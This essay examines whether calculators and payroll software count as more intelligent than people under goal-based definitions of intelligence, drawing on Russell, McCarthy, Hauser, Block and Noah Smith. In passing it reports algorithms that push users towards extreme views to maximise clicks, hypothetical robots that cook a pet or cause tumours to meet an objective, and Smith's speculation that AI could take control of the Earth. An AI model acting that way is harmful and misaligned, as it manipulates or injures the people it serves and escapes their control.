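# Does ordinary software already count as more intelligent than people at its assigned goals?

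## The claim and the definition of intelligence behind it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often define a system as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its goals. This goal-based definition does not mention consciousness or understanding, and it does not require any likeness to a human being. Read literally, it seems to cover ordinary tools. A pocket calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers in an instant and almost never gets the answer wrong. An accounting program posts thousands of invoices overnight, and firms keep using it despite its known faults because they expect clerks to do worse. The definition therefore raises the question of whether the calculator is more intelligent than a person at multiplication, and the accounting program more intelligent than a bookkeeper at keeping books.

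Some people answer yes and conclude that machines more intelligent than people are not new. Others find that answer so implausible that they fault the definition of intelligence that leads to it. A third group replies that the definition always required success at many different kinds of task, so a machine with a single skill never qualified. Much of the dispute depends on small differences in how the definition's best-known advocates worded it.

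### Three wordings of the definition

John McCarthy helped organise the 1956 summer programme at Dartmouth College that is the official beginning of AI as a field. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He thought people, many animals and some machines had it in varying kinds and degrees, and he declined to treat "is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively using only mechanisms that researchers already understand well.

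Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has defined machine intelligence in nearly the same words several times. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls a machine intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". He gave the same definition, worded in the plural, in the first of his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, which McCarty (2021) quotes at length in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*.

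Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system and that they could express mathematically. They settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is any situation or problem it faces, even one as small as a game of tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter (2006) then based a formula on this definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*.

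A payroll program fares differently under each of the three sentences. McCarthy's "in the world" puts the goal outside the machine, so a payroll program's goal is that every employee receives the right money on the right day. Printing correct figures is only part of this, because somebody still has to enter the hours and notice that a man who left in March is drawing a salary in June. But "the computational part" gives the machine credit for the calculation alone. McCarthy's own example illustrates both readings. MYCIN, a 1974 program, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood using rules that its builders drew from interviews with experts. McCarthy reports that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users kept within its limits. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals or death. He added that the usefulness of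 such programs depends on their users having common sense.

Russell's phrase "its objectives" raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear whether a payroll program has any. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. His definition therefore means something different for people and for machines. A person's objectives are their own, while a machine has what this discussion will call an assigned goal, the task that designers or users give it. Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), had a related worry that McCarthy's sentence does not explain what counts as having a goal. For example, it does not settle whether a thermostat is trying to keep the house warm. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on Sutton's 2016 post, Sutton's answer is that a system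 has a goal when an observer understands it better through the outcomes it produces than through its mechanism. Thinking of the thermostat as wanting 20 degrees is useful to a resident but not to a technician repairing it.

The phrase "a wide range of environments" is the main reason a calculator doesn't count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition. They say that intelligence is not the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment. They also allow that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible agent in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. On their account, being the best at one task is separate from being intelligent. Neither McCarthy's sentence nor Russell's includes the condition about a wide range of environments.

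Russell does address breadth elsewhere. He writes that the field's long-term aim is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where people can. UC Davis' *Stuart Russell*, a set of university course slides on his work, lists this aim below his definition of intelligence, which does not mention breadth. The parties disagree, among other things, about whether the aim was implicitly part of the definition.

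### Where the definition came from, and why it won

Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. Later thinkers added probability. "Expected" in Russell's sentence is a technical term for an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In one of his examples, a 20 per cent chance of winning $10 is worth $2 on average and a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 is worth $5, so the second bet is better even though it is less likely to pay. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers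 A to C.

The "as if" matters for the calculator because, as Russell stresses, the theory describes an agent purely from the outside. An eyelid that closes against an approaching finger acts rationally without calculating anything. So a calculator cannot fail the test merely because it has no inner representation of its purpose.

In the Reith Lecture, Russell said that AI had borrowed a definition of human intelligence that was widely accepted in the 1950s. He gave no source, and Willard McCarty, who edits a long-running discussion list for the digital humanities, asked his readers whether anyone recognised it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions, including two candidates from that decade, but neither quite fits. In James Drever's 1952 dictionary of psychology, a creature is intelligent if it is aware, "however dimly", that its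 behaviour bears on an objective. David Wechsler's definition combines acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Drever's definition would exclude a calculator because it lacks awareness, and Wechsler's probably would too. Defining intelligence only as success at objectives looks closer to economics than to the psychology of the time. McCarty had a similar suspicion. He thought that a machine's mode of intelligence had been used to redefine human intelligence, and that this was a greater danger than those Russell was warning about.

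Some early researchers tried to build machines that think as people do, but Russell says the field came to prefer the definition based on rationality. McCarthy's explanation is that AI researchers mostly study problems in the world, and to solve them they are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people or that need far more computing than a brain could manage. He also thought likeness to people was a poor measure of a machine. He argued that a machine that can pass for human in conversation should count as intelligent, but that a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one. Tests designed for people can also make a machine look more intelligent than it is. The number of digits a child can repeat back correlates with the child's other abilities, but even a very limited computer can repeat as many as anyone likes.

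The definition was also practical. Once a designer has written down an objective, the rest is mathematics, much of which other disciplines had already developed. Control engineers minimise cost functions, for example, and statisticians minimise expected loss. Russell uses the term "standard model" for this approach, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He now thinks the standard model is a mistake, for reasons unrelated to calculators. He fears that people will give a very capable machine an objective that differs from what they really want.

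### Software, specifications and bugs

Conventional software is a program whose behaviour follows from rules that people wrote. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by an hourly rate because a programmer wrote that rule. In a trained system, the behaviour comes mainly from parameters (adjustable numbers inside the program) that a training process has set using data or reward. An example is a spam filter that has learned which messages to block from thousands of labelled ones.

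This line is different from the one between AI and other software. MYCIN ran on rules that people had written, so it is conventional software in the sense used here, yet McCarthy lists it among the applications of AI. Russell also includes logic programming, a technique for stating and applying complicated rules, in his survey of the field's achievements, and he names tax calculations and the distribution of government benefits among its uses. These examples make it more reasonable to place a tax program somewhere in the history of machine intelligence.

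A specification is the statement, written or implied, of what a program is supposed to do. Suppose a firm's specification requires its payroll program to pay the ordinary rate for the first 40 hours in a week and one and a half times that rate after that. An employee who works 45 hours at $20 an hour should get $800 plus $150, or $950. A bug is a fault that makes the program depart from its specification. If the program fails to apply the overtime rule in weeks that start in one year and end in the next, and so pays this employee $900, it has a bug.

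Software can follow its specification and still produce bad results if its designers specified the wrong objective. Russell's usual example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers told it to maximise clicks, and in his account it did so partly by shifting users' opinions towards extremes, because people with extreme views are more predictable.

### The argument, step by step

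With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from the calculator to a conclusion about AI goes as follows.

1. Intelligence is effectiveness at achieving goals.
2. Conventional software achieves its assigned goals better than people do, bugs included.
3. So conventional software is more intelligent than people at those goals.
4. People have lived with such software for decades.
5. So AI that surpasses people is not unprecedented.

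The first three steps concern how to classify a calculator. The last two form the argument that AI poses no new kind of problem because people have long lived with faulty software that outperforms them. This report calls it the precedent argument, and one can reject it while accepting the classification.

The wording also shifts from software being more intelligent than people "at those goals" in the third step to AI that simply "surpasses people" in the fifth. A calculator has narrow superiority, meaning that it does better than any human at one kind of task and can do little else. Drawing a conclusion about AI in general from this requires assuming either that future AI will be narrow in the same way, or that superiority at everything is just many narrow superiorities added together. Either assumption might be defensible, but the five steps include no defence of it. The second step has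 a different weakness because it is a factual claim. Whether a payroll system with bugs outperforms a payroll office depends on error rates and on how much a bug should count against the program.

Russell takes the opposing view. In *Human Compatible* he writes that gaining access to considerably greater intelligence "would be the biggest event in human history", and he adds that it might be the last. He first made the claim in a 2013 talk at a London art gallery, where he ranked superintelligent AI above four other candidates, including the end of ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. The phrase became the title of his first Reith Lecture in 2021, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If he is right, we can learn very little about what is coming from our experience with spreadsheets.

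### Who holds which step

The five-step argument seems to have no single author. People hold parts of it, often without any interest in the rest, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to them.

McCarthy clearly accepts the first step. He also gives an example of the second, MYCIN, though he qualifies it with the remark about its limits. His phrase "somewhat intelligent" suggests that he would have credited a good program with some intelligence without ranking it above a person. He draws no lesson about precedent in the article, and he thought human-level AI would probably need new fundamental ideas.

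Russell accepts the goal-based definition as an account of what AI has meant by "intelligence". He is wary of the comparison in the third step because he thinks the abilities of machines and people differ too much to fit on one scale. He says that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. For the same reason, he doesn't expect a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence". He clearly rejects the fifth step. However, he applies his definition a little loosely. He says the click-maximising algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", yet by his own account they pursued their objective with great success on billions of people, so they should rate highly under a strict reading of his definition. He probably also expects an intelligent system to be good at more than one thing.

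Legg and Hutter accept the first step only with their own condition added, so the argument never reaches the third. They observe that numerical computation was once regarded as a hallmark of human intelligence, but is trivial for a machine and so does not test the machine's intelligence. Other AI researchers are divided on whether to include such a condition. Of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's 2007 collection, about six mention a range of environments or tasks, or goals that change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, for example, requires only the best use of limited resources to achieve goals, and an efficient payroll program could meet it.

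Some people object more bluntly that reliability is not intelligence. In a forum thread, *Why do you have a distinction between true intelligence and not true intelligence?*, one commenter proposed that a system is less intelligent the more often it produces bad results by accident. Another replied that this measures complexity or competence, and offered as a counterexample the pocket calculator, which hardly ever goes wrong but which the commenter did not consider intelligent. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* dismisses as "nonsense" an OECD report's definition of AI that, by the article's account, is so broad that any software would count. But someone arguing that a calculator is intelligent could cite the article's concessions that no scientific definition of intelligence exists and that people tend to stop calling a machine intelligent once somebody has built it.

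People who say that ordinary software already qualifies accept the first three steps, and some also make the precedent argument. People who think the definition leaves something out agree that if intelligence were effectiveness at goals, a calculator that outperforms people at arithmetic would be more intelligent than they are at it. They find this absurd, so they reject the first step. People who think intelligence requires breadth accept the first step but take "goals" to mean many goals in many settings, so software that beats people at one task shows only narrow superiority. They can accept all the facts about the payroll program's performance, and that people have lived with such programs for decades, and still deny that this experience is a precedent for a machine that can do most of what people do.

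## The case that ordinary software already qualifies

One argument that ordinary software is already intelligent starts from how people talk. We say that a calculator adds and that a payroll program works out the tax, and nobody says they are only pretending. If adding and working out tax are things that minds do, these machines do some of what minds do, and anyone who refuses to call them intelligent at all should be able to say what is missing. The philosopher Larry Hauser made this argument formal and tried to rule out the usual objections.

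### Hauser's calculator

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, named his calculator Cal and reasoned as follows.

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Hauser argues that calculators think, because calculating is thinking and calculators calculate. Both premises look obvious. A child who works out 17 times 6 in her head is surely thinking, and people buy calculators to do multiplication. Most people still reject the conclusion, but Hauser suspects that their intuition that calculators don't think comes from theory, much like Descartes's conviction that oysters have no souls.

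Hauser's argument is about thinking, which the goal-based definition doesn't require. It still matters here because people often refuse to call a calculator intelligent on the grounds that the person does the arithmetic and the calculator only manipulates symbols. If "calculates" meant one thing for people and another for calculators, the argument would fail in the same way as "banks lend money, rivers have banks, so rivers have something that lends money". Hauser therefore considers four things a calculator might lack and asks whether lacking any of them shows that it isn't really calculating.

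One of the four is consciousness. Hauser rejects any test for thinking that, when applied to people, would imply that they don't think or that nobody can tell whether they do. He rejects consciousness for this reason, since each of us can observe only our own. This seems too hasty, because other people have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history as we do, which is good evidence that they are conscious. A calculator has neither. Someone could therefore consistently require consciousness for thinking and hold that other people have it and Cal doesn't. Hauser's argument is stronger if he means only that we don't check for consciousness before we say that somebody is calculating.

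The second candidate is autonomy, since people say computers can only do what we tell them. If autonomy is a feeling of freedom, it raises the same difficulty as consciousness. If it is a fact about what causes our actions, the objector has to show that some human acts are free in a way no computer's acts could be, and Hauser has no idea how anyone would show that. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, disagreed with Hauser about much else but agreed with him here, and added that calculators can do things their makers never deliberately programmed. On many models, entering a number, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing "=" repeatedly raises the number to higher and higher powers, and the manual often doesn't mention this.

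Hauser takes the remaining two candidates more seriously. One is intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. John Searle objected that a computer's symbols are about something only to the people who use it. Fred Dretske made the objection easier to test. He said that a person's word "dog" means dogs because seeing and hearing real dogs can prompt it, and that a computer has no such connection. Hauser replies that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Dretske's account also fits numbers badly, since nobody perceives a number. Hauser thinks that if meaning two by "2" only takes some contact with pairs of things, Cal could manage it by counting key presses. Rapaport points out that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses, but he thinks it has a better connection, between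 the numerals on its buttons and the numbers stored in its circuits.

The last candidate is unity, the idea that calculating counts as thinking only in something with many other, connected mental abilities. Descartes wanted reason to be a "universal instrument" that could serve in all kinds of situations. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, running a program that adds by the same procedure as Cal. Sparky can do other things, but it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't when both carry out the same steps. Hauser asks anyone who insists on other abilities to say how many are needed, which ones, and why.

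### Rapaport's reply

Hauser first presented the paper at a philosophy meeting in Chicago in 1991. Rapaport's comments there became *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), and the exchange, with Hauser's rejoinder, is in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* Rapaport says he first thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues then convinced him that Hauser was right. In his reply, he tries to do justice to both reactions.

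Rapaport separates two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal then thinks, but Rapaport finds this about as astounding as the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. In the maximal sense, a thing thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities. He treats this as roughly the same as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Being able to do arithmetic doesn't guarantee a pass, so Hauser's first premise is false in this sense.

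Rapaport also asks how simple a thinking calculator could be. Cal Jr. can only add, and MiniCal can only add 2 and 3. MicroCal, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He is tempted to draw the line between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that only have the result written on them, though he admits he would struggle to say exactly where it falls. The goal-based definition needs a similar line, since the cardboard gives the right answer every time. Russell's wording supplies one by basing intelligence on a system's actions, which excludes the cardboard because it doesn't act.

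In his rejoinder, Hauser denied that the minimal claim is trivial, since Searle and Dretske both reject it by saying that calculators don't really add or subtract. He also denied that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense of the word. He added that if only maximal thinking were real thinking, his cat wouldn't think either, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out.

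Hauser probably has the stronger argument about the word "thinks". Rapaport himself says that thinking comes in degrees, with people at one end and pocket calculators near the other, and that fits a single sense of the word better than two. But the comparison with Lake Michigan is a problem for anyone who wants to infer "Cal is more intelligent than a person" from "Cal thinks". The glass contains water in the same sense as the lake, but much less of it. If we rank things by how many mental abilities they have, the calculator comes near the bottom, well below the cat. It ranks above people only if we add "at arithmetic", and Hauser's argument doesn't justify dropping that qualification.

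The first premise also has a gap. A person who carries a piano upstairs is getting exercise, but a crane that lifts it to the same floor isn't. Likewise, perhaps calculating is thinking in people because of how they do it. Hauser says it is enough that Cal follows a procedure that he could follow by hand, and that he would be calculating if he did. This is a good reason to say that Cal calculates, but it doesn't show that everything that follows the procedure is thinking. Minsky (1982) observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most people agree that computers do many things a person would have to think to do, yet still believe that computers will never think. These people aren't contradicting themselves, but they need to say what the person adds.

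The strongest case for the calculator avoids this gap by dropping the word "thinking". It combines Hauser's second premise, that the machine really does arithmetic, with the goal-based definition, on which being "more intelligent at arithmetic" just means being better at it.

### When calculating was a job

Defenders of this view can answer that it still sounds like a trick with words to most people only because people changed the meaning of "intelligence" once machines could calculate. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described what is now called the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page that aims to correct misconceptions about AI, quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." McCorduck found it paradoxical that other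 fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

Arithmetic is a good example of the AI effect because "computer" used to be a job title. Observatories employed computers to work out the positions of planets, and during the Second World War the US Army employed women to compute firing tables for its guns. Six of these women became the first programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer that did ballistic calculations about 2,400 times as fast as a person. People called ENIAC a giant brain, and for decades afterwards "thinking machine" was a common name for a computer. These names suggest that people believed the work of the women ENIAC replaced had required thought.

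The requirements for having a mind seem to change depending on what is being judged. Hauser points out the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals can't do mathematics. Their successors deny that machines have minds because machines lack emotions and sense perception, which animals have.

Changing the standard for intelligence can be an evasion, but it can also correct an early mistake about what a task required. The history of human computers offers some evidence of such a mistake. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and sixty to eighty people did the additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, later described this arrangement as a division of "mental labour".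 He also reported that nine in ten of the people who did the sums knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. So Babbage regarded addition as mental work, but he also had evidence that it took very little understanding. He had that evidence more than a century before the electronic computer ENIAC, so it was not invented to belittle a computer.

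The old standard also misled people when they applied it to machines. Skill at calculation, like the number of digits a child can repeat back, goes with wider ability in people but not in computers. The same is true of skill at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing else. Anyone who had expected a champion machine to be generally intelligent learned that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence, and it was reasonable for them to stop treating chess as a test.

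People also gave worse reasons for denying that machines are intelligent. Critics complained that Deep Blue had won by brute force, searching through huge numbers of positions. That looks like an evasion if the same critics had previously said that winning was the test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. Hauser's demand that we apply the same test to people and machines is useful here. If neuroscientists one day explained completely how people play chess, nobody would conclude that chess players had never been intelligent. Understanding how a machine works is therefore a poor reason to deny that it is intelligent. Requiring many different abilities is a better test, because people pass it easily.

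The AI effect therefore only partly supports the claim that calculators are intelligent. People did once treat calculation as a mental skill, and they sometimes change their standards for bad reasons, but it doesn't follow that calculation alone was ever enough to make something intelligent. Few people had reason to ask whether it was before there were machines that could only calculate.

### Smith's superintelligence

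Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, tells a similar history in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), but draws the stronger conclusion in its title. He says people a hundred years ago would probably have included calculating speed and memorisation in their idea of intelligence. Computers then became vastly better than people at both. According to Smith, people didn't want to call this intelligence because they recognised that the machines' abilities were very powerful but very narrow. Narrow abilities could still be enough for a scientific breakthrough. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to check a very large number of cases and so proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ.

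Smith thinks that language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, supplied what was missing. They handle language, concepts and patterns about as well as people do, and with a computer's speed and memory. In the full essay, reprinted in Asia Times, he suggests that their arrival may have been only the "last mile" on the way to superhuman intelligence, since computers already had most of the superhuman abilities before 2022. He thinks AI may never become much better than the most thoughtful people at deciding where to have lunch, but that it is still superintelligent because it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no human can do. He admits that AI is still worse than people at some things, but says that people have worse working memory than chimpanzees and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent.

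Smith agrees with the calculator's defenders that speed and memory are real cognitive abilities, and that people flatter themselves by leaving them out of the comparison. But he doesn't say that a spreadsheet from 1995 was superintelligent. He treats narrowness as the reason people didn't call such programs intelligent, and he doesn't suggest that those people were wrong.

Smith faces the objection that a mathematician with a laptop also combines human judgement with a computer's speed, and nobody calls her superintelligent. His example of the scientific literature suggests an answer. The laptop can store every paper in her field, but she has to read them at her own pace, whereas a language model also does the reading. If that is right, one system must have both kinds of ability to be superintelligent. Speed and storage may contribute most of the advantage, but a machine with only those would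 not qualify.

Smith still thinks AI is dangerous. In the same essay he bets that AI could defeat humanity and take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the process that produces AI. He allows that he might be wrong about today but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years, and he suggests restricting at least one of these conditions. The subtitle of *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) describes humanity's destiny as "(mostly) out of our hands". In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) he says he is much more worried about catastrophe than he was three years earlier. He thinks a robot army is still some way off, and he most fears a terrorist using AI to design deadly viruses and hack into automated labs to make them. So a person can believe that computers have had superhuman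 abilities for decades and still think the newest ones pose a new kind of danger.

### Can ordinary usage settle it?

AI Myths argues that if "superintelligent" only means exceeding human intelligence, then a basic calculator is superintelligent, because it is far better than any human at basic arithmetic. Superintelligent software would then already be routine in everyday life. By the same standard, one could argue that dogs are superintelligent at catching drug smugglers.

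The page presents this as a reason for choosing a better definition, and it turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Yet it later calls calculators "a form of narrow superintelligence", which is very close to what the defenders of ordinary software want to say. (It also says that only narrow AI exists, a claim that language models have since overtaken.)

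How people talk about machines doesn't settle whether ordinary software qualifies, because usage is inconsistent. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, yet almost nobody credits them with superior intelligence, and AI Myths does so only by adding the word "narrow". But many people who would never say that a calculator thinks will say that it calculates, and will agree that calculating is thinking. Hauser built his puzzle out of these three opinions. Usage also changes over time, and in the 1940s people called ENIAC a brain.

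Researchers can give a word a technical meaning that departs from ordinary usage. Physicists use "work" for a quantity they need in their calculations, and by their definition a porter who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, however tired he gets. AI researchers can likewise define "intelligence" in their own way and say that a calculator has some, even if this sounds odd.

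Something can fit the technical meaning of a word without fitting the ordinary one. A hotel manager who refused to pay a porter because he had done no work in the physics sense would be cheating him. Citing the pocket calculator as a reassuring precedent for AI is a similar mistake, because the calculator is more intelligent than people only in the technical sense, and the reassurance depends on the ordinary one.

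## The case that the definition leaves something out

Critics of the goal-based definition say that a definition of intelligence must be missing a condition if it covers a machine that plainly isn't intelligent. Some make this point with machines much simpler than a calculator.

### The drill press

On 1 December 2021, McCarty asked the readers of his discussion list where Russell's definition came from. He complained that it excludes many kinds of intelligence that people treasure, because it requires a person to have objectives and a reasonable chance of achieving them. He added that the Aristotle passage Russell quotes in support is about practical wisdom, which concerns only things in our power.

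Henry Schaffer, a reader at North Carolina State University, replied to McCarty the next day, warning that he was going to be "a bit obtuse". Earlier that week he had used a drill press, a drill mounted on a stand, to drill into a piece of wood. He reasoned that the press is a machine, and that its action of turning the bit can be expected to achieve the objective of making a hole. He asked whether this made the press intelligent. He granted that it wasn't aware of anything, but he didn't think the definition required awareness.

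McCarty thought the definition missed part of human intelligence, and Schaffer thought it counted machines as intelligent too easily. Both could be right if the definition leaves out something that people have and drill presses lack.

Two other readers of McCarty's list answered Schaffer on 3 December. James Rovira said that people create their own objectives, whereas machines have only the ones we build into them. Maurizio Lana, of the University of Eastern Piedmont, was reminded of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has used household appliances to make a similar point for years. Floridi remarked that only an artificial agent would wash a pair of socks by spinning them in hot soapy water for an hour, though there is nothing wrong with the method. He also said that a dishwasher may clean dishes better than he does, but that it doesn't clean them the way he does or need any intelligence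 to do it. He was arguing against the proposal for the Dartmouth summer programme, which described AI as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. Floridi accepts that we would call the human intelligent, but denies that we can infer anything about the machine from this.

The drill press is a fairly weak counterexample, because Schaffer chose the spot and lowered the bit himself, and the press would have turned the same way if his thumb had been underneath. An agent must also be able to perceive, and the press can't, so Russell could exclude it without changing his view much. He could not exclude a payroll program this way, because it takes in hours and rates, and what it does depends on them.

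In a hostile review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature* in 2019, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, objected that Russell's definition reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, which is skill at finding means to whatever ends one has. He thought this led Russell to absurd examples of overly intelligent AI, including a household robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child and a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Leslie found it hard to see any intelligence in these machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection when she debated Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the debate, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete.

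Leslie and Mitchell are right that we expect an intelligent helper to know that the cat isn't food. But to cook the cat, the robot would have to notice that the child was hungry, find the fridge empty and catch the cat, and most people would think a machine that could do this was quite clever. It may understand that the family would be horrified, and cook the cat anyway because its objective gives no weight to their feelings. We don't call a swindler stupid for ignoring what his victims want. Leslie's examples are therefore less convincing than Schaffer's, because the robot lacks good sense or decent aims, whereas the drill press lacks nearly every ability we associate with intelligence.

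### Does an absurd result refute a definition?

The argument from the drill press is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd. A critic who argues this way doesn't have to offer a better definition. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined someone defining "life" without noticing that the definition made paper clips alive. Anyone could refute the definition by pointing this out, even without a detailed account of what life is.

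The usual reply is that a technical definition doesn't have to match ordinary usage, any more than the physicist's definition of "work" does. The web essay *playing taboo with intelligence* suggests that people who find they mean different things by "intelligence" should stop using the word and say what they had in mind, such as problem-solving ability. That would bring them closer to arguing about facts. If Russell and Schaffer did this, they would agree that the drill press makes good holes, that it knows nothing about wood, and that it can't do much else. They would probably have no factual disagreement left about the press.

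This reply works for a researcher who only wants something to measure, but Russell has claimed more. In the Reith Lecture he applied his definition to people too, and said that perceiving, thinking, learning and inventing "can be understood through their contributions to our ability to act successfully." That is a claim about what intelligence is in people, and it could be false. If a machine could act just as successfully without any thinking or learning, success and intelligence would be different things, even if they usually go together in us.

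People sometimes keep a definition despite its odd consequences. Botanists count cucumbers as fruit because their definition groups together plant parts that develop in the same way. Block allows that a definition of intelligence might also earn its place by contributing to fruitful scientific theories, but he says nobody had given any reason to expect this of the conversation-based definition he was attacking. The goal-based definition has a better record, since engineers have built a great deal by writing down an objective and optimising for it. That gives engineers a good reason to keep it, but it is a weaker reason for anyone who wants to know whether a payroll program is the same sort of thing as a mind.

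### Block's machine

Block proposed that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He was arguing against a later version of the Turing test, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. He tried to refute this by describing a machine that meets the condition but has no intelligence.

The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. For Block's machine, a team of programmers lists every one in which at least one party's replies are all sensible. They might give the machine a consistent character by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a first sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin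 with those three sentences, and it continues this way for an hour. The machine never says anything silly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

Nobody could build this machine, an objection Block raises himself and supports with a rough calculation. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to give sensible replies, the idea of an unintelligent machine with that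 capacity would be contradictory, and he thinks he has described such a machine without contradiction.

A critic might also accuse Block of inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. When we find this out, we stop admiring his chess, and nobody thinks we have changed the meaning of "intelligent". We already accept that a performance can mislead us about the performer if it only reflects somebody else's intelligence.

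The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an explosion in the amount of searching a problem requires. The definition could therefore require a system to give sensible replies without such an explosion, which would disqualify the list. Block says this concedes his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. Another critic, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its internal processes are irrelevant.

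Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He also thinks that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than theirs, much as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it.

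A calculator is mostly unlike Block's machine, because it follows a procedure and routinely gives answers that none of its designers thought of. No calculator contains a list of the products of every pair of eight-digit numbers, which would have about 10¹⁶ entries. This distinction is close to the one Rapaport was tempted to draw between a device that carries out a procedure and a card with the answer printed on it. A payroll program is somewhere in between, because somebody thought of the overtime rule but not of the $950 it produces for a particular employee in a particular week.

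Block wouldn't call either of them intelligent, because he thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more about it. His machine therefore shows at most that good answers aren't enough for intelligence. Whether the calculator is intelligent depends on a further condition that he never states.

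Block's example also suggests why narrow performance is poor evidence of intelligence. Payroll clerks used to look up the tax due on a wage in a printed table, but nobody could make a table for open conversation. A machine that copes with almost anything we ask must therefore have a better method than looking up the answer. We can't infer much about how a machine does one fixed task perfectly, because a table might be enough.

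In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that the missing ingredient is the machine's relation to the world. He holds that a tool has only the derived intelligence of whoever designs or uses it, and that only an organism, or something that maintains itself as organisms do, has intelligence of its own. This excludes the drill press and the calculator. But he also says that all living things are successful and therefore intelligent, so moss would qualify, while a program that proved new theorems would not. Anyone who thought it absurd to call a drill press intelligent should also doubt that moss is.

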